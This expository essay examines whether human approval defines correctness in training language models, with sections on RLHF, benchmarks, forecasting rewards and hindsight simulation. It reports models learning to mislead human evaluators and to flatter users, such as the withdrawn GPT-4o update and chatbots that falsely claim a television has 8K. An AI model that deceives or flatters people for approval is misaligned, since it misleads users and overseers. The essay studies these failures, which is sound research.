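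Reward models add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models departed from human preferences when an answer was vague or full of technical terms, but shared people's preference for answers that agreed with them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward models on several subjects, concluded that accuracy on such a test is necessary for good RLHF training but doesn't guarantee it. The test was a better guide to how well a reward model would pick the best of several finished answers.

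### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to technical questions and 50 of them are right. Raters approve 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 65%, and 45 of the 65 approved answers, or 69%, are right. If developers train the model on these ratings and raters then approve 35 of the wrong answers and still 45 of the right ones, approval rises to 80%, although the model still gets 50 answers right. The share of approved answers that are right falls to 45 out of 80, or 56%.

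Someone who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell this from real progress. Suppose instead that training had raised the number of right answers to 80 out of 100, and raters still approved 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They would approve 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for the same total of 80. If approval defines correctness, the two models are equally good. But half of the first model's programs fail when run, compared with one in five of the second's.

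Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness before and after training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers checked the model's choices against answers from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and checked its programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

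Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. All of them earned more for accurate verdicts. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a general reward model fitted to votes from a public comparison site and once with a specialised one fitted to judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to approximate a rater who tries a couple of simple cases.

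| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

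Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward model, readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority vote of independent readers with that error rate would be wrong more often than a single reader.

In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the students' error rate by 14.4. If correctness had not changed, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to wrong programs, as in the example. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on actual correctness, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often.

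In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model received too little text to work out the answer. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they had no way to tell whether an answer was right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

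Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

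Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to read everything. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that the original paper never mentioned the limits. They still accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how much this experiment reveals about normal practice.

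The criticism is convincing for the questions about passages, and we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect there. The criticism weakens the programming result less, but the reward in that experiment came from two tests, so the result concerns an incomplete check as much as a human rating. The rerun supports using ratings as evidence, since a reward model fitted to people's votes led to much more accurate answers once it was given the passage. Both teams needed the known answers to discover this. They couldn't have distinguished the original setup from the corrected one by the reward alone, because it rose during training in both.

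### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the tendency in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

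Before the release, OpenAI ran a trial comparing the new version with the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not publish figures on whether the model made more factual errors, or an experiment that separated the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. Its account of the part those ratings played is therefore its own judgement, but a plausible one, because people and reward models both tend to rate agreement highly.

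Whether code works doesn't depend on whether a user likes the answer. If a model tells a programmer that his broken median function is fine, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up, the function is broken even while he is pleased. Someone who thinks preferences define correctness could reply that the complaints came from users too, so one set of preferences corrected another. That is a fair description of a dispute about tone, but not of one about whether a function works.

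### Running the program and checking the proof

The obvious alternative to asking raters is to test the answer. A test compares what a function returns with the correct value, so clear comments or a confident explanation don't affect the result. Anyone can repeat the test, and a developer can run it on thousands of answers without hiring raters. A training signal that comes from a test, a proof check or an event, rather than from a rater, is called an outcome reward.

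A proof can cover every case, including those that no one thought to test. For example, a proof that a function returns the median of every list covers infinitely many cases. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from the rules. An argument with a gap fails this check, however persuasive it is.

The proof checker confirms only the statement it receives. For example, it would accept a valid proof that function A returns the median of every list of odd length, but A could still be wrong for a user who has four numbers. Formal statements can also mean something different from what a reader expects. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the user's question, and can get this wrong.

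### When the answer key is wrong

People who write tests also make mistakes, and two prominent sets of test problems contained many. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. It succeeds if the changed code passes the tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after 93 software developers helped screen out problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

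In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. In roughly 36% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In about another 19%, they checked for features missing from the description.

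OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes even a pass hard to interpret. A model may pass because it learned the required function name from the project's published code, while a more original solution fails.

Auditing problems that models tend to fail is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it will mostly miss tests that are too lenient. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated lenient tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes that AI systems had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

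METR estimated that inconsistency by having the maintainers also review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. They could object to a change because it didn't do what it was supposed to, broke other code, or was poorly written. The first two objections point to errors that the tests missed. The third often concerns the project's coding standards, which a program can fail to meet and still return the right result every time.

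Answer keys in mathematics can contain errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation, with answers that a program can check. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems across the whole collection. An error can be in a problem's wording or its stored answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower. Where the stored answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly lost the point. A developer who had used that answer as a reward would have trained the model to repeat the mistake.

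### What the corrections appealed to

These failures seem at first to support the view that human judgement defines correctness. People wrote the tests and answer keys, engineers overruled the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and maintainers rejected code that had passed. If people can always overrule a test, their approval may seem to be the real standard.

But developers had also approved the faulty tests when they screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and OpenAI's auditors found fault with them in 2026. The auditors probably noticed something the developers had missed, since nobody had changed the tests or the descriptions in between. If approval made a test fair, these tests would have gone from fair to unfair without any such change. Anyone can check the auditors' finding by searching a problem's description for the function name that its test requires.

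As with the median, people chose the definitions behind a mathematical answer key, but a wrong answer in the key was already wrong under those definitions when its author wrote it.

People's decisions matter when a task description is incomplete. If the description doesn't specify a name for a new function, a solution can use any name, and a test that requires a particular one is too strict. If the project later added a name to the description, a solution with a different name would then be incorrect. That decision would change the task, but whether a solution completed the task would still depend on the code.

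Maintainers' verdicts on quality are the best support for using ratings to define correctness. When a maintainer rejects working code because it doesn't fit the project's style, there may be no separate fact that could prove her wrong, particularly if she sets the style herself. But the maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted, so a single verdict is an unreliable sign of what a project wants. If a maintainer rejects a change because she says it breaks another part of the program, she is making a prediction, and running that part will show whether she is right.

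Disagreements between raters and tests are therefore worth investigating, without assuming that either is right. The test may be too strict if careful engineers approve a program that fails it, or a test may be missing if a maintainer rejects a program that passes. Someone could find out which of the two web applications worked by opening the polished one and trying its main function.

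## Rating forecasts compared with scoring them by outcome

A rater can test a function that computes a median by running it, but can't test a forecast about the Bank of England that way. Forecasters instead use a rule to score each stated probability against the outcome, then average the scores over many events.

### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If a forecaster states the probability q, the score is (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

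The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. The proof is short. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability p, her expected score for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left-hand side weights the two possible scores by p, the probability that the event happens, and 1 − p, the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying out gives the right-hand side. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what she states, and (q − p)² is zero only if q equals p. Stating any other probability makes her expected score worse, whether she exaggerates or hedges.

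Suppose a bag holds seven red balls and three white ones, and several answers state the chance that the next ball will be red.

| Stated probability of red | Brier score if red | Brier score if white | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A rater who thinks the bag holds nine red balls will prefer the 90% forecast to the 70% one, even if she understands the Brier score perfectly, because she expects 90% to score 0.09 and 70% to score 0.13 (lower is better). The developer learns from her preference what she believes about the bag. A reward model fitted to ratings like hers will give the 90% forecast the higher reward, even though counting the balls would show that she is wrong.

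Counting balls can't give the probability for a forecast about the Bank of England. The nearest equivalent is the probability that the available evidence supports, and forecasters disagree about what that is. The proof doesn't require them to agree, because it applies to each forecaster's own belief. Average scores over many events show whose beliefs were more accurate.

Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests preserving a model's calibration with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between its confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.42 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. The penalty would therefore encourage the model to claim certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.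 Squaring the difference removes this incentive.

### When the closer forecast wins

A developer might try to avoid the effect of the rater's mistaken belief by waiting for the draw and preferring whichever forecast turned out closer. The ball is red in 70% of draws, and in those draws the 100% forecast is closer than the 70% forecast, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives the 100% forecast a reward that is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, although its expected Brier score is worse.

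The same happens with any pair of forecasts. The higher one is closer whenever the event occurs, so for any event that is more likely than not, the higher forecast wins most comparisons, and 100% does best. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, since 0.85 is how often 100% is actually closer. If the starting model gives the two forecasts equally often, the optimal model gives 100% in 70% of its answers when β is 1 and in more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

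This problem arises in forecasting contests that award a prize only to the best scorer. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

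Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far their score is ahead of the others'. With two forecasters, each one's chance can be one half plus half of their lead in Brier score. In the bag example, the 100% forecaster then wins 45.5% of the time instead of 70%. For contests with many independent events, they propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster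 approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

A developer can use the same idea without a lottery by recording how much better one forecast scored. When the ball is red, 100% beats 70% by 0.09. When it is white, 70% beats 100% by 0.51. The expected score for 70% is therefore better by 0.09. If the developer weights each comparison by its margin, the Bradley–Terry model puts 100% about 0.89 below 70%. The winner of each comparison is the same as before, but the rare large losses of the 100% forecast now count for more than its frequent small wins.

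### What people like in a forecast

Psychologists disagree about how much people value confidence in a forecast. In a 2004 study, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two invented financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various shares would rise, along with whether the shares rose. One adviser was well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

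Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reached a different conclusion in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reported 11 studies with about 4,800 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

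These results conflict less than they seem to. Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, while Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared uncertain advice with predictions stated as certain. A rater could prefer "70%" to "the Bank will cut rates" and still prefer "90%" to "70%". Neither study used forecasts written by language models, in which a page of argument may influence a rater more than the probability at the end.

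Preference ratings can also make a model too cautious, as OpenAI suspected when InstructGPT hedged on a simple question about a cannonball. Too much caution worsens a forecast's expected score, as overconfidence does. For the bag with seven red balls out of ten, stating 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as stating 90% and worse than the 0.21 for stating 70%.

Showing raters the outcome could also bias their ratings. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge a doctor's decision to operate. Participants rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases. A rater who sees a red ball may likewise decide that 100% was the better forecast all along.

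### Calibration after preference-based training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report includes a well-known comparison of the model's calibration before and after post-training, which included RLHF. It uses expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

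That was in 2023, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) still describes the same pattern, in which instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It gives several possible reasons. Models may adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. And *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

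According to *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026), Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in RLHF favour confident answers. Two modified training methods that calibrate the reward model reduced calibration error and maintained accuracy. The bias may come from raters who like confidence, or reward models may learn to use confidence as a shortcut because confident answers are more often right in their training data.

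But training on correctness can cause overconfidence too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematical problems and found them already badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 0.3. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, without using human preferences, made this worse.

A reward for correctness alone is the same whether a model gives its answer with 60% or 99% confidence, so it doesn't correct overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested this on three small language models. The models were most overconfident when trained on correctness alone, and well calibrated when trained with a reward based on the Brier score. Scoring forecasts by outcome instead of by rating is therefore not enough. The reward also has to depend on the stated probability through a proper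 scoring rule, under which a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it believes.

### Building a training set from past events

To train a model on outcomes, developers need thousands of questions that have been settled but whose outcomes are not in the model's training data. They start with a model that finished pre-training before a known date, the knowledge cut-off, and choose questions settled after that date. For each question, they pick a forecasting date and give the model only information published by then.

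In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026. One asks whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model saw articles up to 15 January. A separate system then read later articles and recorded whether the event had happened, without seeing the forecast or judging its reasoning.

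A model can look far better at forecasting than it is if it has access to information from after the forecast date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the evidence, when a supposedly old source contains later information, from leakage through the model's own training data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that early reports of models forecasting almost as well as the best humans partly relied on questions settled before the model's training cut-off, or on searches that returned articles from after the event.

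Researchers have tried two main ways of preventing leakage. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles, in which a model can search only articles dated up to the forecasting date. The archive's reliability depends on these dates, and websites sometimes revise an article without changing its original date. The archive uses the publication or modification date in the page's data, or the date a crawler collected the page if the page has neither.

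*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the model can't have read the outcomes. The system collects questions from 72 websites each evening, has the model search the web and make forecasts, and looks up the answers the following evening. But the model can still visit prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price roughly equals the probability that traders give the event, so some of the model's improvement may come from learning to look up other people's forecasts.

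### The reward and its results

Once the outcome is known, a program can calculate the reward −(p − outcome)², where p is the model's forecast. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, because training maximises rewards. The model produces several forecasts for the same question, and the program compares each forecast's reward with the average. Training makes reasoning that led to above-average rewards more likely and other reasoning less likely.

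In a 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each of five proper scoring rules. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores about −4.6 and a forecast of 50% scores about −0.7, so this rule penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. The Beta(8,8) rule gives the most weight to differences near 50%, and the Beta(2,8) rule to differences at low probabilities. The researchers tested the models on 965 new questions.

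| Reward used in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The original model did only slightly better than that, and training roughly doubled its advantage. In theory, all five rules reward honesty equally, but a model trained on a limited number of examples can still forecast differently depending on the rule. The researchers trained most versions only once, so the small differences between the top four could be due to chance, though the improvement over the original model is less likely to be.

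In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, uses the Forecast-Dojo archive and returns to each event on several dates, so one outcome provides feedback on several forecasts. It lowered GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. These scores can't be compared with the ones above because many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them.

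To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the articles found by the original and trained models to several language models that couldn't search. The trained model's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. But when both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that the Brier score gives direct feedback on.

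Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days on up to 500 questions a day. When they tested all the versions on the same 500 questions, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. On some days the trained models also beat GPT-5.4 with web search on a broader test, but that test had at most 50 questions a day.

### Why ranking by closeness still helped

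An earlier experiment seems to contradict the argument against choosing the closer forecast. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models each make a pair of different forecasts for 9,427 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They marked the forecast closer to the outcome in each pair as preferred, then trained the models on these pairs by direct preference optimization.

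On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and a DeepSeek model's from 0.212 to 0.197, about as good as the much larger GPT-4o. Versions trained on the same forecasts with randomly assigned preferences scored 0.214 and 0.212, so most of the improvement came from the outcomes and not from reading more news.

The squared error in the Brier score discourages overconfidence in the test, as the paper suggests, but not in training. The training data contained only the order of two forecasts, which is the same whether they are ranked by squared error or by plain distance from the outcome.

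The results show the expected shift towards extremes. The share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, and the share that missed by more than about 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4's forecasts changed similarly.

Ranking forecasts by closeness to the outcome helped overall, probably because the original models were too cautious. Their scores were not far below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Suppose an event is 85% likely given the news, and a model forecasts 60%, for an expected score of 0.19. Moving to 100% overshoots but still improves the expected score to 0.15. Ranking by closeness pushes such a model in the right direction and does harm only once the model has gone too far. Training that stops early and keeps the model close to its starting point may never reach that point.

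The experiment shows that outcomes contain useful information even after being reduced to a choice between two forecasts. It doesn't show that this choice is a good final target. To test that, researchers would have to compare it with training on the same pairs weighted by their difference in Brier score, and continue training long enough to see whether the forecasts become too extreme.

### How a proper score can lose its effect

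Even with the Brier score as the reward, a common training step can bring the problem back. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards vary. The division keeps training steps at a similar size.

In a group with only two forecasts for the bag, 70% and 100%, the rewards are −0.09 and 0 if the ball is red, each 0.045 from the average. If it is white, they are −0.49 and −1, each 0.255 from the average. Without division by the standard deviation, the 70% forecast earns more over many draws because its gains are larger, though less frequent. The division turns both 0.045 and 0.255 into 1. The 100% forecast then gains 1 when the ball is red (70% of draws) and loses 1 when it is white (30%), as if the developer had recorded only which forecast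 was closer.

Larger groups keep some information about the size of the differences, but the distortion remains. In the AlphaBet paper, Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that this version of GRPO pushes a model towards. For the bag, the formula gives about 84% when the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, it gives about 93%, and the forecasts continue towards certainty in this way.

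Their experiments agreed with the theory. With the division, forecasts became too extreme and the Brier score steadily worsened during training. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues therefore left out the division when they trained AlphaBet, as Turtel and colleagues did in their 2026 comparison.

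### The noise in a single outcome

Proper scores reward the better forecast only on average. In the bag example, a forecaster who says 90% scores better than one who says 70% whenever the ball is red, so after one draw the worse forecast has a 70% chance of being ahead. After ten draws, with the ball put back each time, that chance falls to about 15%, with a 23% chance of a tie. After a hundred draws it is about 1%. A developer who trains on real events sees only one outcome per question and needs many different questions to average out the luck.

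In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured this difficulty with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a yes or no at random, so a problem with the answer 70 came out as "yes" 70% of the time. The model received only the result of the draw.

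After 512 problems, models trained on the true answers got about 75% right, while those trained on the random draws got about 65%, slightly worse than a model Levy rewarded only for using the right format. When he trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up giving every event a 50% probability, which guarantees a score of 0.25 without any forecasting.

Levy then used prediction-market prices as the training target, because they give estimated probabilities, while outcomes give only a yes or no. Small models trained this way came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But he measured success by agreement with the market, so a model that copied the market's mistakes would have scored well, and no model could have been shown to forecast better than the traders.

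In October 2026 Levy added a note saying that he had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation and that this weakened his results from training on outcomes. His experiments therefore don't show that outcomes are too noisy to learn from. Later researchers succeeded without the division, which suggests that models can learn from outcomes, although these researchers also used larger models and different questions.

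Training on market prices also uses human judgement, but as evidence of what will happen. A trader who pays 80 pence for a contract that pays £1 if the Bank cuts its rate will lose her money if it doesn't. Her opinion affects the price, but the Bank's decision determines whether she was right to pay it. A rater who prefers the 80% forecast usually neither gains nor loses from that decision.

### When people dispute what happened

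Someone also has to record the outcomes, which is harder than it sounds. One of Levy's questions was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. Under the rules, a strike counted only if it hit the other country's territory, so an intercepted missile did not count. A language model that summarised the news reported missiles fired just after the ceasefire began, some of them intercepted, and concluded that the answer had to be yes. The forecasting model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, while the market gave it less than 1%.

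That disagreement came from misreading the news and the rules, but sometimes the rules themselves are unclear. In 2025 Polymarket traders disputed whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit to a NATO summit, with well over $100 million in trades depending on the answer. Several news outlets had described his outfit as a suit, but the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who settle such disputes by voting, decided it was not one.

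The token holders' preferences determined the payments. But their vote settled only what "suit" meant in the contract, as people settle the definition of a median, and didn't change what Zelensky wore. A model trained on this result would learn how the token holders voted, which might not help a user who wanted to know what the president would wear.

Developers usually avoid the problem by removing ambiguous questions, as Turtel and colleagues did in both studies. That gives cleaner training data but leaves the model with less practice on the questions where wording matters most. Developers also lose questions when outcomes aren't available in time. Han and colleagues discarded an average of 36% of their questions because they couldn't find the outcome on the following evening. If websites are quicker to report that something happened than that it didn't, the remaining questions will make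 events seem more common than they are.

A question about interest rates is easier to settle because the Bank publishes its decisions. The question's author should still say whether an announcement on 31 March counts if the new rate takes effect in April, so that forecasters who disagree are disagreeing about what the Bank will do rather than how to read the question.

### How models compare with markets and skilled forecasters

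*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) presented a system that its developers described as the first to forecast at near human levels. How close a model comes depends on which humans it is compared with. Lee and colleagues report that on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.096 in the summer of 2024. The median forecast of a group of ordinary people scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122. Claude matched the public's combined forecast but was clearly behind the superforecasters.

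In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. It estimated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so these scores can't show how the strongest models of October 2026 compare with superforecasters.

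Forecast-Dojo (Ye et al., September 2026) compares 12 models with market prices on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. Searching the news archive improved every model's forecasts, but none did as well as the market prices on the same dates. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, and the market had 0.498. AlphaBet, tested on the same events, scored 0.626, close to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 but well behind the market.

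The traders had an advantage because they could use any source, while the models had only an archive of news articles. But the researchers had removed questions on which the market was already almost certain of the right answer, and the traders would have scored well on those. A market price also combines the forecasts of many people, who bet more when they are more confident, so a model that scores worse than the market might still forecast better than most of the people trading on it.

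## Judging answers when no outcome or test is available

Brier scores and market prices both depend on an outcome that someone can eventually check. For some important questions, that outcome comes too late or never. A council that wants a sea wall to last 80 years has to choose between two kinds of concrete now. A laboratory can speed up salt damage to a sample, but it can't reproduce 80 years of storms. The world's population in 2090 won't be known in time to train this year's model to forecast it. If Britain doesn't rejoin the European Union by 2032, nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of how rejoining by then would change its trade.

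Research on forecasting with language models tends to leave out questions that no outcome or test can settle. Xu and colleagues, for instance, limit their survey to predictions that can be checked against outcomes. But users still ask such questions, and human judgement is often the only training signal developers have for them.

The case for relying on ratings is therefore stronger here than anywhere else, but ratings still don't define correctness. Which kind of concrete the council's engineers prefer has no effect on whether it will crack. The question about trade is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what would have happened. If there is no such fact, the question may have no correct answer, and a high rating wouldn't make an answer correct.

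### How a model can influence its own rating

People usually rate advice before acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that such a rating depends on the rater's prediction of the outcome. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help buying a television rates the conversation partly by how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

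Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and none of the three televisions on offer has it. If a chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing. If it falsely tells her that option A has 8K, she buys A. The result counts as 1 if she gets what she needs at the lowest price, 0 if she buys nothing, and −1 if she buys something unsuitable. Just after the conversation, she expects 1 from the false answer and 0 from the honest one. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these expectations as scores, she prefers the false answer 73% of the time. After unpacking the television, she knows the false answer was worth −1, and under the same formula she prefers it 27% of the time.

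Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages, which in simplified form are:

Value in foresight = average of U(s), with s drawn from b(s|z)

Value in hindsight = average of U(s), with s drawn from P(s)

When a user is choosing a television with a model's help, s is a possible state of the world, such as option A having 8K resolution, and U(s) is her utility in that state, meaning how well things turn out for her. Her state of mind after the conversation is z, and b(s|z) is the probability she then gives to s. Training on immediate ratings rewards the model for raising the average of U(s) weighted by b(s|z), which it can do by changing what she believes. The model can't raise the average weighted by P(s) just by making her more optimistic, because P(s) comes from a separate simulation that doesn't use the conversation to predict what the television is like.

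### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real purchases would be slow and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. In their method, called hindsight simulation, a real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a choice. A language model then simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that outcome.

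Tests of the method covered three settings, in which a chatbot advised people on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each task offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table, but the user couldn't and had to ask. Some tables left a feature unspecified, so an honest chatbot would have to admit it didn't know.

True utility ranges from −1 to 1. A user who chooses nothing gets 0, and one who chooses an option that fails her requirement gets −1. If the option meets her requirement, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, a user who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one is $1,000 gets about 0.67.

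During the main training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of human evaluators and also supplied the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train smaller models. The table gives the shopping results for one of these, Llama-2-7B, after reinforcement learning. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1 as well.

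| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

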